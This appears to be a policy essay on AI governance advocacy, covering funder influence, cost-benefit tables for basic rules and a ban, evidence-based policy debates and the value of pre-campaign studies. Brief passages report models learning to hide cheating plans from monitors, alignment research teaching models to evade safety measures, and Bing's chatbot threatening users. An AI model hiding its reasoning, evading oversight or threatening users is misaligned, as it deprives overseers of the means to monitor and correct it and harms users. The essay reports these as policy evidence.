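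In December 2025 the funder, Coefficient Giving, advertised for someone to help build the AI governance field's capacity for "strategic communications".

The evidence on biological weapons is a useful test of whether this money distorts what lawmakers hear. Berger and Oehlsen discuss two papers that appeared together in a 2024 Politico article. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that the models of the time didn't substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Both findings can be true, since a model may give help that an attacker could also have found elsewhere. An advocate who cited only the first paper would give lawmakers a badly incomplete picture.

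Coefficient Giving had funded the groups behind both papers. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to work that strongly challenged its views. This is decent evidence that its money doesn't buy researchers' agreement, but weaker evidence about advocates, who choose which findings to repeat.

Ordinary arguments for advocacy also contain overstatements. In his 2023 post, Muehlhauser justified ambitious regulation partly by saying that 50% of experts saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome. Such figures describe the experts who answer a survey, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics have faulted the best-known survey, by AI Impacts, over who did not respond. Green-Lowe wrote that researchers had demonstrated mathematically in 2021 that many AI designs will seek power. The mathematics concerns idealized agents that find the best possible plan for their goals, and it doesn't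 establish that the training methods companies use will produce such agents.

ControlAI at least disclosed that its estimates of a ban's chances came mostly from gut feeling. Donors could reasonably ask other groups to disclose the basis for their estimates too, and to share the briefing materials they give lawmakers. None of these cases proves that advocates have misled Congress on anything important. Lawmakers also hear plenty from the other side. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, although many worked on other issues.

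### Green-Lowe's case for acting now

In the fourth post of *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argues that the field already knows enough to support several basic laws. Under all of them, a chief executive would have to consult somebody else before releasing a billion-dollar model. That could be an outside auditor, an insurer, a regulator, or a safety researcher whom the law protects from retaliation. Stronger liability would have a similar effect, because the company's own lawyers would warn about the risk of expensive lawsuits.

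Green-Lowe argues that executives receive much of the profit from an early release but bear only a small part of the harm if it goes wrong. This incentive would exist whether superintelligence arrived in 2027 or 2047, so he thinks the date doesn't need to be settled first. He also doubts that waiting would make laws easier to write, since the technology is changing faster every year.

He estimates that the strict system his organization proposed would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. He compares this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion even at a deliberately low value of $1 million per life.

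Combining his calculation with the tournament forecasts shows how much the size of the risk matters. The table assumes extinction would kill eight billion people and spreads the risk evenly over the 77 years to 2100. It shows how much of the risk a law would have to remove to cover its cost. The ban's cost of $1 trillion a year in lost benefits is invented.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Expected loss per year | Share that basic rules must remove | Share that a ban must remove |
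|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, median forecaster | $395 billion | 0.27% | More than all of it |
| 3%, median AI expert | $3.1 trillion | 0.03% | 32% |
| 12%, AI expert at the 75th percentile | $12.5 trillion | 0.01% | 8% |

Basic rules easily pass this test even with the lowest estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore a weak argument against audits and whistleblower protections, as long as these do more good than harm.

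The case for a ban depends on the numbers they distrust. A ban isn't worthwhile at the forecasters' median risk estimate of 0.38%, but it easily is at the experts' higher estimate. The result also depends on the value assigned to a life. At the $10 million that US policymakers use, expected losses are ten times as large, and a ban would be worthwhile even at 0.38% if it removed about a quarter of the risk. Counting future generations would strengthen the case further.

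### Whether the argument extends to a ban

Green-Lowe concludes that the right amount of regulation "is not zero", which is a much weaker claim than that superintelligence should be banned. He argues that his basic measures are cheap, adjustable and unlikely to drive companies abroad, but a ban is not clearly any of these.

A ban also requires taking a position on the questions that divided Muehlhauser's colleagues. In 2020 he asked whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or shift development to countries with lower safety standards. An audit rule wouldn't shift much development, because an audit costs very little compared with training the model. A national ban might well shift it, which is why serious supporters of a ban want it to be international.

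Dickens believes a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI development would be the best outcome. But he decided not to spend much time evaluating policies, because he thought many could help and the field needed more advocacy in general. That is a reasonable way to choose between causes, but it isn't enough to justify a large campaign for one particular ban. Dickens himself would like someone to work out what enforcing a pause would take.

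Supporters of a ban do have one good reply, which is that a moratorium requires less scientific knowledge than auditing. An auditor has to know which tests would reveal a dangerous model, and nobody fully knows that. Regulators could stop large training runs without understanding what the models would have become. A moratorium may also be easier to undo than a catastrophe. The lack of knowledge is therefore a reason to stop for someone who already thinks the risk is high, but a reason to oppose such an expensive law for someone who doesn't.

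Dickens's more general answer to fears about imperfect laws is that legislatures amend them all the time. In a brief review of historical cases, he found that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not, though there were counterexamples. This supports starting with modest rules, but it offers less reassurance about a ban that takes years to negotiate, because its opponents would have to negotiate again to correct it.

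### The dispute over evidence-based policy

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors called for "evidence-based" AI policy, arguing that policies involving a heavy commitment should meet a high standard of evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. If the law waits for proof, companies benefit from keeping quiet, and they hold much of the information outsiders would need. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a reason not to write down the dangers they find, because a memo about a danger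 can help the other side in a lawsuit.

They also compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's, quoting a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act without reasonably positive evidence. The resemblance is striking but doesn't prove much, because someone who asked for evidence about a harmless technology would use the same words.

The more useful part of the paper distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing certain models. *Process* rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report an accident. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

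They list 15 such measures, including risk assessments by outsiders, reports on how people use a model after its release, and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the European Union had nine fully in place and five partly in place. The United States had one fully in place, a government AI institute.

The line between the two kinds of rules isn't always clear. An outside audit is a process rule if the company only has to publish the result, but a substantive one if the company can't release its model until the auditor approves. Process rules also produce useful evidence only if someone reads the reports, so funding Watney's testing body may be as important as the reporting rules.

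Casper and colleagues also distrusted the other side's motives. They found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks. A longer version in July 2025 did disclose such ties.

By then the two camps wanted much the same things. The longer version warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to delay action. It recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Newsom had been working with some of the same academics on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in June, three months before he signed SB 53.

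The remaining disagreement is about laws that restrict what companies can build or release. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that superintelligence might come soon but that most proposals for governing it were premature. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) criticizes Ball and others for taking catastrophic risk seriously and then opposing the bills that address it. Most of their objections, such as vague wording or too few enforcement staff, would apply to almost any law. Salib thinks critics should reject a decent bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to expect a legislature to offer it.

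This is a good rule for a bill like New York's RAISE Act, which let companies choose their own safeguards. It is less helpful when the doubt is whether a bill would do harm, because the status quo might then be better. Salib also expected no federal action on AI safety soon, but federal bills have since appeared, so waiting for a better bill looks slightly more reasonable than it did in June 2025.

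### Findings that changed the advice

Research and experience in 2025 and 2026 made some plausible policies look worse. A few years earlier, a legislator might have required companies to train their models not to write down plans to cheat. Experiments at OpenAI and Google then showed that penalizing such reasoning can teach a model to hide it (see the section on research), so the rule would have made monitoring harder.

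Watney gives a similar example. Two or three years before he wrote, safety researchers generally wanted companies to train models on alignment research so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view in 2026 was that companies should leave this research out, because it can teach a model how to evade safety measures. A law based on the earlier consensus would have required companies to do something many experts now think is dangerous.

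Other policies have become more attractive. Laws like the RAISE Act focus on the release of models, but the agent incidents of 2026 drew attention to what companies do with their systems before release. At an event on these failures, a director at LawAI said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about how companies use AI internally. An advocate still using a 2024 draft would probably ask for too little in this area.

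Findings about what AI can do also go out of date. RAND's reassuring paper on biological attacks tested the models available at the time. By February 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic had said their models were getting close to being able to help design biological weapons. A donor who pays for a study like RAND's should expect to pay for another before long.

Some proposals can be shown to fail without new experiments. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh traces proposals through detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, and finds that some fail despite looking great at first. This is close to the exercise that Muehlhauser's commenter had found missing in 2021. It is cheap, but the results depend heavily on who writes the scenarios.

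### What a study is worth before a campaign

A study is worth paying for if it might change what the advocates do. As an invented example, suppose a group plans to spend $10 million on a campaign for a policy that has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing harm. After allowing for the chance that the policy never passes, the donor values the campaign's expected benefit at $40 million if the policy helps, and its expected damage at the same amount if the policy does harm.

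Without a study, the campaign is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 40 − 10 = $6 million, so the group should go ahead. Now suppose researchers can first study the policy and reach the right answer 80% of the time:

- They give a favorable answer 62% of the time, made up of 56% when the policy really helps and 6% when it does harm. The chance that the policy helps is then 56/62, or about 90%, and the group should run the campaign.
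- They give an unfavorable answer the other 38% of the time. The chance that the policy helps is then only about 37%, and the group should keep its $10 million.

The plan with the study is worth 0.56 × 40 − 0.06 × 40 − 0.62 × 10 = $13.8 million. That is $7.8 million more than the plan without it, so the group should be willing to pay up to that much for the study. A year of a researcher's time costs $200,000, so the study would almost certainly cost far less.

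The result depends on how much damage a bad policy would do:

| Damage if the policy does harm | Best plan without a study | Best plan with an 80% accurate study | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | Run the campaign, worth $16.8 million | Run it whatever the study finds | Nothing |
| $40 million | Run the campaign, worth $6 million | Run it only if the answer is favorable | $7.8 million |
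| $80 million | Don't run it | Run it only if the answer is favorable | $11.4 million |

The first row is like a reporting rule, whose worst likely result is some wasted paperwork. The same study is worth nothing in that case, because the campaign would still be slightly better than doing nothing even if the answer were unfavorable. This supports Green-Lowe's impatience about basic measures. The last row is more like a ban, where the group shouldn't start without the study, and the study could turn a campaign not worth running into a good one.

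A study's value also depends heavily on its accuracy. In the $40 million case, a study that is right 60% of the time is worth only $600,000, and one that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing because the group should ignore it. The group should skip the 60% study if waiting for it creates more than a 9% chance of missing the opportunity to pass the law, but it could accept a risk of up to 57% for the 80% study.

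It is hard to say how accurate a real study would be. Muehlhauser's experience suggests that another general paper on whether faster AI progress is good or bad would do little better than chance. Narrower questions look more promising. Researchers can check whether a bill's wording covers models that a company uses only internally, or whether there are enough auditors to carry out the audits the bill requires. A donor could ask the researchers in advance which answer would make an advocacy group drop or rewrite its bill. If they can't name one, the study will probably only delay the campaign.

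A good answer is useful only if it comes in time and someone can act on it. Advocates would have benefited from a careful estimate of whether the trade in the Great American AI Act was worth making, but the ads against it began before the draft came out. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, thought that opposition from House Democrats and doubts among Republican leaders would probably stop the bill even if the trade was good. A study of the final text could hardly have changed the bill's fate, but one started months earlier might have influenced what the sponsors wrote.

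The calculation counts only one campaign. If two other groups were planning equally large campaigns for the same policy and would act on its findings, the 80% study would be worth about $23 million to the three groups combined. No single group has a reason to pay for the others' benefit, so it makes sense for an outside donor to fund this kind of research. The donor with $100,000 could pay someone to spend six months testing the wording of a bill that several groups are about to support.
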